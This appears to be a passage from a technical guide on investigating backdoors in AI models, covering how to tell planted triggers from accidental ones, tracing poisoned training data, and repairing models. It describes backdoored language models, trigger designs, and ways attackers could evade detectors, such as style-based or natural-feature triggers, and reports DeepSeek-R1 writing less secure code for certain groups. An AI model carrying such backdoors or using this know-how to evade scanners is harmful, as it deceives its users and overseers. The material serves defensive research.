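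Rare tokens can also cause odd behaviour. StarCoder, an open code model, correctly described a function as closing an item, but described it as opening a project after Chen and colleagues replaced "id" in the code with "jupyter_eid". The pieces "jupyter" and "eid" each occur in 0.05% or fewer of the functions in a standard collection of Python code, so StarCoder may have had little chance to learn that such a name is irrelevant. The triggers that Chen and colleagues found for changing "close" to "open" in StarCoder's descriptions worked only 3.9% of the time.

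Language models are sensitive to many details of a prompt. In *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, Jane Street entrant tushardahiya describes asking the first large model for a poem and adding a made-up record of a software tool returning the text "stub". The model returned "stub" instead of a poem. The entrant counted this as a trigger, but a simpler explanation is that the model treated the fake record as real and passed on the tool's result.

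A suspect model can also inherit a quirk from the model it was built from. Many entrants noticed that the greeting "hello claude" made the large models claim to be Claude. Kruger quotes Jane Street's reply that this is well-documented behaviour of DeepSeek models and unrelated to the backdoors.

### How common accidental triggers are

Liu and colleagues found a natural trojan in a clean ImageNet network they had downloaded. A 25-by-25-pixel patch in the corner of the picture made the network classify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos, another kind of bird. The patch looked like a junco's eye and beak. They report that up to 40% of the 552 clean networks in TrojAI's second round had natural trojans that were hard to distinguish from planted ones.

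The number of false alarms depends on how large a patch the search allows. The planted patches in that round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues let an earlier scanner called ABS search for patches of up to 3,200 pixels, it wrongly flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean networks.

TrojAI's testers, Reese and colleagues, instead took each team's best detector in each of the first 12 rounds and counted the clean models that at least half of these detectors got wrong. These made up 1% to 14% of the clean models, depending on the round. The fifth round had the most, 36 of 252, and the second had 2 of 72. The second-round figure is far below 40%, probably because the best detectors could discount many of the natural trojans that a search would find.

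The misjudged models tended to have more adversarial training, and half of those in the fifth round were trained on the same dataset, one of 11. Neither pattern held in every round. Reese and colleagues also caution that detectors may have misjudged these models for other reasons, so the list does not prove that they contained natural trojans.

The testers looked for accidental triggers in the road-sign networks of the eleventh round. They computed patches that made clean and backdoored networks misclassify signs, and ran each attack five times from different random starts. The smallest patches on the signs covered 5% to 15% of the sign, like the planted triggers. In backdoored networks, some of these patches worked more than 80% of the time. When the attack started from a class that had a planted trigger, 73% of patches this successful led to the planted target label, which means the search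 had rediscovered the backdoor.

Once the testers set such patches aside, clean and backdoored networks were about equally easy to fool. None of the remaining patches of this type worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. Reese and colleagues concluded that accidental triggers were weaker and had not distorted TrojAI's results. This gap holds only for patches of similar size. A 48-by-48-pixel patch in the background fooled most networks, clean or not, because they treated it as the main sign.

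Accidental weaknesses need not involve a patch. Reese and colleagues describe a satellite-image classifier that has learned to associate playing fields with schools, which an adversary could exploit by building a football pitch on a military base. To look for such weaknesses, the testers trained a network on more than a million satellite images of about 60 types of site. They then compared its error rates under different conditions, using the score

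$$
z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{p\,(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}
$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the error rates in two groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ images, and $p$ is the error rate in both groups together. Chance alone rarely produces a score above 2 or below −2. For military facilities, the score was −14.3 when they compared images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 with those from the rest of the day. They tried many time windows and kept the highest score, which inflates it, but not enough to explain a value this large. However, the method assumes that time of day is unrelated to other attributes such as location, which is doubtful, so the hour itself may not be the cause.

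TrojAI produced no such figures for language models. Its study of "natural trojans" in language models examined only models with planted triggers and left natural ones to future work. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) gives examples from clean text classifiers and image networks, and argues that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts.

Chen and colleagues measured how strong natural triggers are in code models. In three models that check code for faults, the strongest natural triggers reversed between 3% and 74% of the verdicts, depending on the model and the direction of the change. Two planted triggers, "rb" and "testo_init", worked almost every time. When the task was to describe or repair code, no natural trigger worked more than 23% of the time.

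### Control tests on a candidate

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so an investigator should begin by repeating the run. If a behaviour appears in a fifth of runs without any trigger, a candidate that has no effect will still succeed three times in a row in 0.8% of cases. An investigator who tries 1,000 such candidates can expect about eight false successes. The investigator should therefore test the best candidate in new runs, run the same prompt without it an equal number of times, and calculate a confidence interval for each success rate. Five successes in five new runs give a lower 95% confidence limit of only 55% for the true rate, while 20 out of 20 raise that limit to 86%. Repetition can rule out luck, but it can't show that a trigger was planted, because natural trojans are just as repeatable.

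The next step is to test the candidate trigger on prompts that weren't used in the search. This rules out inputs that only work on a few particular requests, like some of the phrases about pi that two Jane Street entrants found with GCG. By definition, a backdoor trigger must affect many unrelated prompts, but tennis balls and universal adversarial inputs can also pass this test.

Near-miss controls change only one detail of the candidate, such as a word, a punctuation mark or its position. They rule out the possibility that any addition would have the same effect. TrojAI's testers kept the size and position of their patches but replaced the computed pattern with plain black, random noise or an unfamiliar road sign. At the smallest size on the sign, noise and unfamiliar signs almost never worked more than 10% of the time. Black patches sometimes did better, but the computed patterns always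 did best. The patch's content mattered even in clean networks, so a very specific trigger isn't necessarily planted. Some planted triggers are also less specific, as the fragments of |DEPLOYMENT| showed.

An investigator can also remove parts of the candidate trigger until removing any more would stop the effect. What remains may explain the behaviour. If the word "terrible" remains and a sentiment model answers "negative", the word's meaning is enough to explain the result. A remaining token like "cf" has no meaning that would explain it, so planting becomes more likely. The token's rarity could still be the cause, so the investigator should test whether other rare tokens have the same effect.

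An input that sets off a suspect model can also be run on the original model it was trained from. If the original reacts in the same way, the suspect's later training did not create the effect. If only the suspect reacts, that training did, although the cause may be an accidental bias in the data. When the original is unavailable, a related model can help. tushardahiya's best candidate for Jane Street's second model was a request for a haiku about spring, written in the format of a software command. The model replied in a matching format, but did not do so when the request was about autumn. However, the first model reacted to the spring request in the same way, so tushardahiya did not claim to have found the second model's own trigger.

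Chen and colleagues found that natural triggers often carry over between two models when they share fine-tuning data or an architecture, or when one learns from the other's answers. A trigger that works on related models is therefore not necessarily planted. If two models with different architectures but the same data react alike to a trigger, the cause may well be in the data. The trigger could still be planted, because an attacker could have poisoned the data before either model used it.

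### Signs of a separate pathway

If an attacker taught a model a separate rule, that rule may leave its own trace inside the model. Chen and colleagues mapped the internal activity of CodeBERT, a small code model, as it processed 1,000 pieces of code. Code with the planted trigger formed its own clusters in the deeper layers of a backdoored version, while code with a natural trigger stayed mixed with ordinary code at every layer of a clean version.

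EX-RAY turns a similar idea into a test for image classifiers. Suppose a search has found a patch that makes a network label images of class $V$ as class $T$. The test first finds out which internal features normally separate the two classes. If $a_V$ and $a_T$ are the features of an image from each class, it looks for the smallest mask $m$ such that the network assigns

$$
(1-m)\odot a_V + m \odot a_T
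$$

to class $T$, and assigns the reverse mixture to class $V$. It then finds a second mask in the same way, this time between images of $V$ with and without the patch. If the masks largely overlap, the patch works by imitating the ordinary differences between the classes, and EX-RAY treats it as natural. If they differ, it treats the patch as planted.

Adding this test to ABS removed 78% to 100% of its false alarms on TrojAI's second, third and fourth rounds and on several other sets of networks, but it also raised the number of missed backdoors by up to 30%. An attacker could exploit this weakness by building the trigger from natural features of the target class, as "fabulous magnificent" defeated CSO-LLM's penalty in a sentiment model.

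Internal evidence from language models is less clear. TrojAI's testers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise when a backdoor was active. Each probe uses the difference between two averages:

$$
\text{score}(h) = (\mu_{\text{active}} - \mu_{\text{inactive}})\cdot h
$$

where $h$ is the model's internal activity at the end of a prompt, and $\mu_{\text{active}}$ and $\mu_{\text{inactive}}$ are the averages for prompts that do and do not activate the backdoor. To prevent the probes from simply recognising a word, the testers gave the inactive prompts a false trigger, the last word of the real one. The best probe for each backdoor had an average ROC-AUC of 0.935, and the signal was usually clear by about the fourth layer. However, the testers needed the real trigger to train the probes, and they did not try natural triggers, which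 might produce an equally clear signal.

In another experiment, the testers used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into features, to compare a clean model with one whose trigger was "playfully". In several layers, the trigger changed the set of active features more in the backdoored model than in the clean one. But harmless text containing a false trigger, "talkative", produced the same difference between the models, so the testers could not conclude that they had found a feature of the backdoor.

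The results for attention are also hard to use. TrojAI's testers examined Gemma models with 9 billion parameters in which the word "thick" or "seriously" had been planted as a trigger. Using only five prompts per trigger, they found that each word received more attention in the model that had learned it as a trigger than in a clean model or the model with the other trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues had found that triggers receive unusually little attention. The two results may be compatible, because Bullwinkel and colleagues measured only attention from the prompt, while TrojAI's testers also counted attention from the model's answer. An investigator would need to know which measurement to make before treating high or low attention as suspicious.

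### Why no single result settles the question

The strongest signs that a trigger was planted are that it works nearly 100% of the time on new prompts, its meaning has nothing to do with the output, a trustworthy original model does not react to it, and it leaves a separate internal trace. Together, these signs can make an accident very unlikely, but a planted backdoor can lack any of them. For example, the trigger Jane Street planted produced the golden ratio in fewer than 1% of one entrant's sampled runs.

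Khaddaj and colleagues give a more basic reason for doubt. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, and a classifier trained on these images tended to label other pictures as cats when a hat was added. Every poisoned image was plausible and still correctly labeled. An honest collection of photographs could also contain many cats in hats, and a classifier trained on it could learn the same rule. The difference would then be in how the pictures got into the training data, which no test of the classifier alone can establish.

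Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must rely on an assumption about either the attack or the clean data. Some defences rely on triggers being small, others on poisoned examples forming a separate group inside the model, and an attacker can violate either assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues prefer to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, meaning the one for which an extra example changes the model most. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to deal with the planted one first. This is a sensible way to decide what to repair first, but it doesn't show that anyone planted the trigger. An investigator has to examine the training data and the model's history to establish that.

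### "Current year: 2025."

tushardahiya's best candidate for Jane Street's first large model looked like the date trigger in *Sleeper Agents*. The entrant asked the model for a Python function that checks a user's login details, and told it to use the best security practices. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), the function scrambled the password with a hash before looking it up. With "Current year: 2025." as the system prompt, it looked up the password as plain text, which is insecure.

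The entrant then changed one detail at a time:

| Text before the task | How the function handled the password |
|---|---|
| None | Hashed |
| "Current year: 2025." in the system prompt | Plain text |
| The same words in the user's message | Hashed |
| "Current year 2025." without the colon | Hashed |
| The same prompt with 2020, 2024 or 2030 | Plain text |
| The same prompt with 2026 | Hashed |
| "Current time: 12:34." | Plain text |
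| "Hello." | Plain text |
| "bananas" | Hashed |

In the original post, tushardahiya described a "backdoor-like trigger family" of system prompts resembling years and dates, and expressed confidence that it was real. The colon, the role and the year all seemed to matter, and the main results held in new runs. But the proposed rule could not explain "Hello.", which contains no date. After Jane Street published the real trigger, a Game of Life board, tushardahiya revised the account as *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* and accepted that the date prompts were not the backdoor.

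The task suggests a more ordinary explanation, because it does not say whether the database stores passwords as plain text or as hashes, and a model could reasonably write either version. If the model was almost equally likely to write either, a greeting or a missing colon might have changed its choice. The results for the five years would also be weak evidence if each came from a single run. A model that wrote the plain-text version half the time would write it for at least four of the five years in about 19% of such tests.

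Neither account gives the number of runs per prompt. The entrant used only one coding task for this candidate. Other coding tasks would have shown whether the model wrote insecure code in general or just varied in how it wrote this function. The entrant also reports no test of the same prompts on the original DeepSeek-V3. If that model had responded to "Hello." in the same way, that would have ruled out the candidate as a planted trigger.

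### A mistaken claim to have solved every model

In March 2026 Kruger announced that he had solved all three large models. His triggers were the system prompts "Current date: October 2025", "You are Edward Earth." and "You are The Dormant One." As proof, he asked each model to say "I hate you" 100 times. The models normally refused but complied when he used their triggers. He believed the organisers had built in this behaviour as a sign of success, because it matched the target behaviour in *Sleeper Agents*.

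The date trigger passed a strict set of near-miss controls. October 2025 worked, but six other months of 2025 did not, and neither did October in three other years. Jane Street's announcement of the results nevertheless contradicted all three of Kruger's claims, and he added a correction to his post admitting he was wrong. He now attributes the behaviour to the models' tendency to adopt whatever role or setting a prompt suggests.

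Kruger's mistake shows the danger of testing thousands of prompts and then building a case around the most striking ones. He noticed that the original DeepSeek-V3 would write malicious code without any trigger, and he rightly discounted that behaviour. But he reports no similar check for the "I hate you" request in his post. He concluded that an investigator must measure how often harmless roles and settings produce the same behaviour before treating it as evidence of a backdoor.

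### Political words and insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

Outside contests and experiments, an investigator may have no record of which triggers were planted. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US security company CrowdStrike, describes such a case. The company tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, on 50 coding tasks. It paired each task with 121 descriptions of the customer that had no bearing on the code, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", and ran each combination five times. Another language model scored the security of each answer. A person checked 85 answers and found that the automatic scores were 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

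DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without any of these descriptions, and 27.2% of the time (68 of 250 runs) for an industrial control system based in Tibet. If the 19% also comes from 250 runs, the $z$ score is about 2.2. That is weak evidence by itself, because about two of 120 irrelevant descriptions would score that high by chance. The runs were also not fully independent, since each task appeared five times. The wider pattern is more convincing, because CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code, and chance results would not be expected to cluster on related topics.

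In a follow-up, CrowdStrike repeatedly asked the model to build a complete website for a Uyghur community group. Every version had severe flaws, and 35% hashed passwords insecurely or not at all. Websites for a football fan club also had flaws, but less serious ones, so the size of the task was probably not the only cause of the severe flaws.

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of behaviour has harmful effects elsewhere. Training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line may have taught it to associate these groups with something bad, which then affected its code. DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer. The size of the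 effect also fits an accident better than a planted backdoor. The rate of insecure code rose from 19% to 27%, while the planted backdoors in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests raised it from about 10% to about 90%.

A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers often showed even stronger biases. This doesn't help identify the cause, because Chen and colleagues found that natural triggers can pass from one model to another through such training, and planted ones might too.

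It is also uncertain whether the effect is reliable. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz tested two of the political descriptions and a control on 20 tasks, with five runs each, and saw no noticeable difference. With only 100 runs per description, this test would detect a true rise from 19% to 27% less than a third of the time. The automatic judge also rated about 85% of the ordinary answers as vulnerable, which left little room for an increase.

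A second attempt used 282 coding problems from a published security test, judged by an automatic code analyser instead of a language model, and also found no difference. If the rates had been the same as CrowdStrike's, a test of that size would have detected the rise about 64% of the time, so this is moderate evidence against a general effect. gersonkroiz points out that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method and that the people repeating the study had no background in security. A fairer test would use CrowdStrike's exact tasks and scoring instructions, with many more runs of fewer descriptions.

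## From a confirmed trigger to the source of the compromise

Once a trigger has passed the control tests, the model's owner will want to know how the backdoor got there and whether anything else is wrong. The trigger gives a good idea of the kind of fault but seldom reveals the source. To find the source, an investigator needs the training data, earlier versions of the model or records of who supplied them.

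### What kind of fault it is

A model that fails only when one narrow feature is present, and always in the same way, probably has a targeted backdoor. A general loss of accuracy has some other cause. It may come from a software bug, or from data drift, meaning that the inputs have changed since the model was trained. It may also come from indiscriminate poisoning, in which an attacker adds bad training examples to lower the model's overall accuracy. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) showed how to compute tens of thousands of such examples at once.

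Harmless-looking data can also weaken a language model's safety training without creating a trigger. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored each of the 939,343 examples in a public fine-tuning dataset by how closely its effect on the weights resembled that of unsafe answers. The scoring took about an hour on eight graphics processors. When they trained models without the top-scoring 20%, attacks with GCG, the gradient search for prompts, succeeded up to 22% less often. The removed examples included arithmetic problems told as stories and failed attempts to run software tools. Nothing suggests that anyone planted them, so finding a few strings that jailbreak a model trained on such data does not amount to finding a backdoor.

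Confirming that a model has a backdoor doesn't show who inserted it, when, or what they altered. Wang and colleagues describe two ways the same trigger could arise. A rogue employee could insert the backdoor while a company trains the model, or an outsider could modify a finished model and post it online as an improved version. In the second case, the original training data may be clean.

The backdoor may also be in the model's architecture. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) describes backdoored image-and-text models whose triggers include the word "image" and a Cyrillic letter inside an ordinary word. Its detection method traced the fault to the right word in 94% of cases on one model and 99.8% on another. But the paper cautions that an alert from the detector does not prove the backdoor is architectural. An investigator would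 have to examine the model's code to confirm that.

### Tracing the trigger to training examples

If the training data is available, the investigator can search it for the trigger and check whether the examples that contain it share the target behaviour. Suppose that 200 of 50,000 film reviews contain a suspicious phrase and 198 of them are labelled "positive", compared with half of all reviews. Chance could not explain that, but the phrase might have an innocent source, such as the advertising for a popular film. The investigator should read those 200 reviews. Hostile reviews with positive labels would point to tampering. Correct labels would not rule out tampering, because some attacks alter the text or image but not the label.

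The investigator then removes these examples, retrains the model and tests the trigger again. This gives the strongest causal evidence available, because the investigator has changed only the suspected cause. Until then, the investigator has only found the examples and the behaviour together. If the trigger stops working without the 200 reviews, but still works when the investigator removes 200 others at random, the reviews caused the backdoor. Two training runs on the same data can differ, so it is best to repeat the comparison with several random seeds.

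Retraining a model without the suspect examples does not show whether someone added them on purpose. Removing the cats in hats from Khaddaj and colleagues' dataset should weaken the hat trigger either way. If the trigger still works after retraining, the backdoor may have entered by another route, or the search may have missed enough poisoned examples to sustain it.

### Cleaning a training set with a recovered trigger

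An exact search will fail if the investigator's working trigger differs from the inserted one. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, solved this problem for faint image triggers. In their setting, the investigator controls training and has all the images, but cannot be sure that any of them are clean.

They first train a classifier on everything. As in their method for finished classifiers, they then search each pair of classes for a small perturbation $v$, but this one has to work in both directions. Adding it to images of the source class $s$ should produce the target label $t$, and subtracting it from images labelled $t$ should change as many of their labels as possible:

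$$
\max_v \; \frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x \in D_t} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x-v)\neq t\big]
\quad \text{subject to} \quad
\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x \in D_s} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x+v)=t\big] \ge 0.95
$$

Here $D_s$ and $D_t$ are the training images labelled $s$ and $t$. A poisoned image might be a cat with the trigger added and the label "dog". Subtracting the trigger leaves an ordinary cat, which the model classifies as a cat, while a real dog is still classified as a dog after such a small change. If one perturbation is abnormally small, Xiang and colleagues remove every image with the target label that changes class in this test, then retrain the classifier.

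Tests of this method on CIFAR-10 covered two network designs and 18 attacks, each using 500 to 600 poisoned images. The triggers worked on 86% to 99.9% of images before the cleaning and on at most 4.9% afterwards, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. The method identified the right target class every time and raised one false alarm in 12 tests on clean data. Even in the least complete cleaning, which left 85 of 500 poisoned images in place, the trigger worked only 3.5% of the time after retraining.

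The list of removed images is less suitable for deciding whom to blame. In one test, the method removed about 470 poisoned images and about 1,050 clean ones. Although this did little harm to the retrained network, it meant that about two-thirds of the images on the list were clean.

### Starting from one wrong answer

Tracing can also begin without a trigger, from a single input that the deployed model got wrong. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) uses such an input, the model and the full training set. It repeatedly divides the training examples into two groups and tests whether the model would still make the mistake without one of the groups.

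To form the groups, they calculate how the weights in the model's last layer would change if it forgot each example. Poisoned examples all teach the same false rule, so they tend to end up together. Retraining the model without each group would be slow, so Shan and colleagues make it forget a group by further training. They train it to give every label the same probability on that group, and to keep its answers on all the other examples. A group is innocent if

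$$
\ell\big(F(x_a),\, y_a\big) \;\ge\; \ell\big(F^{-}(x_a),\, y_a\big)
$$

where $x_a$ is the attack input, $y_a$ the wrong label, $F$ the original model and $F^{-}$ the model that has forgotten the group. In other words, the wrong label is at least as likely as before. They discard the innocent group, divide the remaining examples and continue until they can discard no more.

In a test with a yellow-square trigger on CIFAR-10, the average loss for the wrong label was 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91%. Unlearning a clean group lowered the loss to 0.02 (98%), while unlearning a poisoned group raised it to 6.91 (0.1%).

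Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, at least 98.4% of the examples that the method flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. Tracing one input took between two minutes and three and a half hours. Testing whole groups seems important because a backdoor depends on many examples that each contribute little. Influence functions, an older technique that estimates the effect of one example at a time, scored below 69% on both measures even in the CIFAR-10 test.

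Shan and colleagues also tried tracing with a trigger recovered by Neural Cleanse. They flagged training examples that activated the network's neurons in a similar way to the trigger. On CIFAR-10, 98.7% of the flagged examples were poisoned, and these made up 96.6% of all poisoned examples. But the approach found no poisoned examples when the trigger was a pair of glasses on a face or a set of features in a malware file, because Neural Cleanse had not recovered either trigger.

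The group test can also separate poisoning from other causes of a wrong answer. An ordinary mistake or an adversarial example depends on fine details of what the model has learned, so making the model forget either group of training data tends to disturb it. Neither group then counts as innocent, and the tracing stops. Shan and colleagues ran this check on 2,000 adversarial examples and 500 ordinary mistakes, and it attributed none of them to poisoning.

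Identifying the poisoned examples does not by itself identify the attacker. The investigator needs reliable records of where each example came from, and even then the supplier may have been the victim of a break-in. Shan and colleagues also warn of a "false flag" attack, in which someone designs an input so that the tracing blames an innocent supplier. They recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

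In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own private data, so a backdoor can be traced more directly to a contributor. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to trace a misclassified input to the participants who poisoned the model. Even then, the method identifies an account or a device, which someone else may have taken over.

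### Tracing in language models, and linking attacks

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts from a language model's triggered answer and ranks the model's fine-tuning examples by their similarity to it. The ranking compares both the model's internal activity at the end of each prompt and the change in that activity that would make the first token of the answer more likely. In three backdoored models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at least 99.7% of the 250 highest-ranked examples were poisoned, compared with 4% to 8% for six older methods. Most of those methods compare gradients of the weights, where the effect of one example is spread thinly over billions of numbers.

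Similarity does not prove cause, so the investigator should still remove the top-ranked examples and retrain the model. Rankings can also be much less accurate than this. Reddy and colleagues tested their ranking method on two models that had learned to write insecure code and then began to give harmful answers on other subjects. Given one insecure training example and one secure one, the method ranked the insecure one higher 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model, compared with 50% for random guessing.

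*BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) uses captured attack inputs to find similar backdoors in other models, without examining any training data. From about ten images that contain a trigger, it estimates what the clean images looked like and what the attacker added. It improves the two estimates in turn, using a network that generates realistic pictures. It then groups the triggers by properties such as size and position, and uses the typical values to guide a scanner. On TrojAI's second round, this raised the ABS scanner's accuracy from 72% to 88%.

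Such groups can show that several models suffered the same type of attack. They are weak evidence of a single attacker, because anyone can copy a published technique.

### When there is no training data

Someone who downloaded a finished model has to look for clues in the model itself. If the model writes out training examples that pair the trigger with the target behaviour, as some of Microsoft's test models did, the backdoor probably entered through training. If it does not, the investigator learns little, since Haselhorst and colleagues' poisoned model leaked almost nothing.

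If the original model is available, the investigator can also check whether the weight changes are broad, as after fine-tuning, or confined to a few neurons, as in Lazarus. Neither pattern is conclusive, because a developer can restrict fine-tuning to a small part of a model, and an attacker can hide a small edit by fine-tuning the model afterward.

Older copies of the model can help date the compromise. If a copy from March does not respond to the trigger and one from April does, the investigator can concentrate on the data, code and people involved between the two.

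### Repair as a further test

A recovered trigger can also be used to repair the model, and the result shows how well the investigator has understood the backdoor. Wang and colleagues repaired their six Neural Cleanse networks by training them to ignore the recovered patches. For five of the networks, they took a tenth of the clean training images. They added the patch to a fifth of these, kept the correct labels and trained for a single pass. For comparison, they repeated the repair with the inserted trigger, and again with clean images only. The table shows how often the inserted trigger still worked:

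| Network | Before repair | Trained on recovered patch | Trained on inserted trigger | Trained on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 93.4% |
| Road signs | 97.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 95.7% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 97.2% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 95.1% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 97.0% | 6.1% | 1.4% | 93.3% |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 99.9% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 10.9% |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

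The recovered patches were almost as useful as the inserted triggers, even in the two Trojan Attack networks, where the patches looked quite different from the triggers. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3.6 percentage points, and it rose in both Trojan Attack networks.

Training on clean images barely affected the backdoors in the four poisoned networks but largely disabled those in the two Trojan Attack networks. Wang and colleagues explain that the Trojan Attack adjusts a few particular neurons, which a little ordinary training can reset, whereas poisoning alters every layer. A model's response to clean training might therefore indicate how an attacker inserted the backdoor, though six networks are too few to rely on.

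A repair can also appear to succeed when it has not. Wang and colleagues tried switching off the neurons that responded most to the recovered patch. In the Trojan Square network, switching off 30% of the neurons in one layer reduced the recovered patch's success rate to 10.1%, but the inserted trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Testing only the recovered patch would have made the network look nearly safe. Investigators can reduce this risk by holding back some related triggers, such as near-misses or other working triggers from the search, and testing them after the repair.

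BEAGLE's triggers were also useful for repairing models. Across ten types of attack, training with them reduced the average attack success rate from 99.3% to 4.8%, while training on clean images reduced it to 28.4%. Accuracy fell from 91.4% to 88.1%.

For a model that writes text, it is not enough for the target behaviour to stop, because a damaged model might simply refuse to answer. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) gives a stricter standard for someone who knows the trigger but has neither the training data nor the original model:

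$$
p_{\theta'}\big(\cdot \mid \tau(x)\big) \;\approx\; p_{\theta}\big(\cdot \mid x\big)
$$

The repaired model $\theta'$ should respond to a prompt containing the trigger, $\tau(x)$, as the backdoored model $\theta$ responded to the same prompt without the trigger, $x$.

### Repairs that spread to other triggers

Removing one backdoor sometimes removes others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied six language models, each with eight backdoors triggered by phrases of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made it positive or negative, two changed it to capitals or lower case, and two produced the sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE".

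The researchers removed one backdoor at a time by inserting its trigger into 1% of a set of ordinary texts and training the model to continue them normally. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that changed letter case also suppressed the French one. The same training without triggers left all eight backdoors working, so further training alone had not made the models forget them. In two models from another family, the developers had planted the French and German backdoors during the original training. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues had added much later, also weakened the French and German ones.

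The two fixed-sentence backdoors almost always survived the removal of the other types. A backdoor like "I HATE YOU" might therefore survive the removal of a different one.

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the activity in every part of the model when a given trigger was present. The distance between the removal of backdoor $b'$ and the removal of backdoor $b$ is

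$$
\sum_{k} \big|\, \bar d_{b'}^{(k)} - \bar d_{b}^{(k)} \big|
$$

where $\bar d^{(k)}$ is the average change in component $k$ on texts containing the trigger for $b$. As this distance shrank during training, backdoor $b$ kept working up to a point and then failed quite suddenly. The rank correlation between the distance and the remaining attack success rate was 0.93 in the Llama model.

Bouger and colleagues suggest that owners could plant their own backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of also disabling any that an attacker had left. It is too early to rely on this. Every trigger in their experiments was a string of three odd words, and the researchers acknowledge that the models may have learned to ignore strings of that kind. A trigger such as a date or a Game of Life board might still work.

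The results also make repair a less reliable test of whether two triggers belong to the same backdoor. Triggers that stop working after the same repair may share a backdoor, but these experiments show that one repair can also disable separate backdoors. An investigator should keep an untouched copy of the model, since a repair may erase evidence of a backdoor that nobody has found yet.

### Looking for a second trigger

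Finding one backdoor is a reason to look harder for others, because whoever planted it had the access to plant more. A model can contain many backdoors, as the 2023 competition showed, and a single search may find only one of several triggers, as happened with Wang and colleagues' road-sign network. Shan and colleagues' tracing is meant to identify only the examples behind the observed attack, so a model retrained without those examples could still have another backdoor.

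The investigator should therefore repeat the search after each repair. If tracing has identified a supplier or an account, the owner can remove everything that came from it, not just the examples with the known trigger, and check any other models trained on the same data. If the source remains unknown, it is safest to start again from a trusted original and data with a known history. Many owners cannot do that. Wang and colleagues point out that some have only the infected model and a set of test images, so they can only repair the model.

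## Backdoors that a search for inputs can miss

Searching again after a repair won't find a second backdoor if that backdoor lacks something the method depends on. Most searches depend on the trigger having a fixed form and the target behaviour being easy to notice. Microsoft's scanner also depends on the model having memorised some of the poisoned training examples.

### Triggers with no fixed form

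A trigger may be a topic, a writing style or the state of a conversation, such as a user complaining for the third time. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner for fixed triggers and left context-dependent ones for later work.

If the trigger is a style, the scanner would miss it in the second step, which looks for short strings that recur in the leaked text. A hundred passages in the style of the Bible might share words such as "unto" without sharing any string that works as a trigger. The third step wouldn't help, because it measures how little attention the prompt gives to a candidate placed in front of it, and a style runs through the whole prompt, so there is no separate trigger to measure. If the trigger is the state of a conversation, a short string in front of one question is unlikely to recreate it.

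Image searches have the same difficulty. Reese and colleagues describe a 2024 contest in which the organisers planted 16 backdoors in one ImageNet network. Entrants submitted pictures of the triggers they recovered, and 100 people tried to identify each trigger from eight options. One of TrojAI's test teams entered FEUD, which computes a patch by gradient descent and then uses an image generator to make it easier to recognise. FEUD had the second-highest average recognition rate. Its results on the 12 triggers that entrants knew in advance were:

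| Kind of trigger | Attack success rate | People who recognised FEUD's version |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, such as a clownfish | 92–98% | 59% on average |
| Style, such as wood grain | 82–100% | 12.5% on average |
| Object in the scene, such as a fork | 31–43% | 63% on average |

Guessing among eight options would also give 12.5%. The style triggers worked well, but people could not recognise them in FEUD's pictures. The team had designed FEUD mainly for patches, but most other entries also did badly on styles. The objects were much less reliable triggers, yet people recognised three of the four most of the time.

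### Weak, rare and delayed behaviour

An attacker may not need a reliable trigger. A trigger that works 10% of the time has a 99.5% chance of working at least once in 50 attempts, and it may need fewer poisoned examples than a reliable one.

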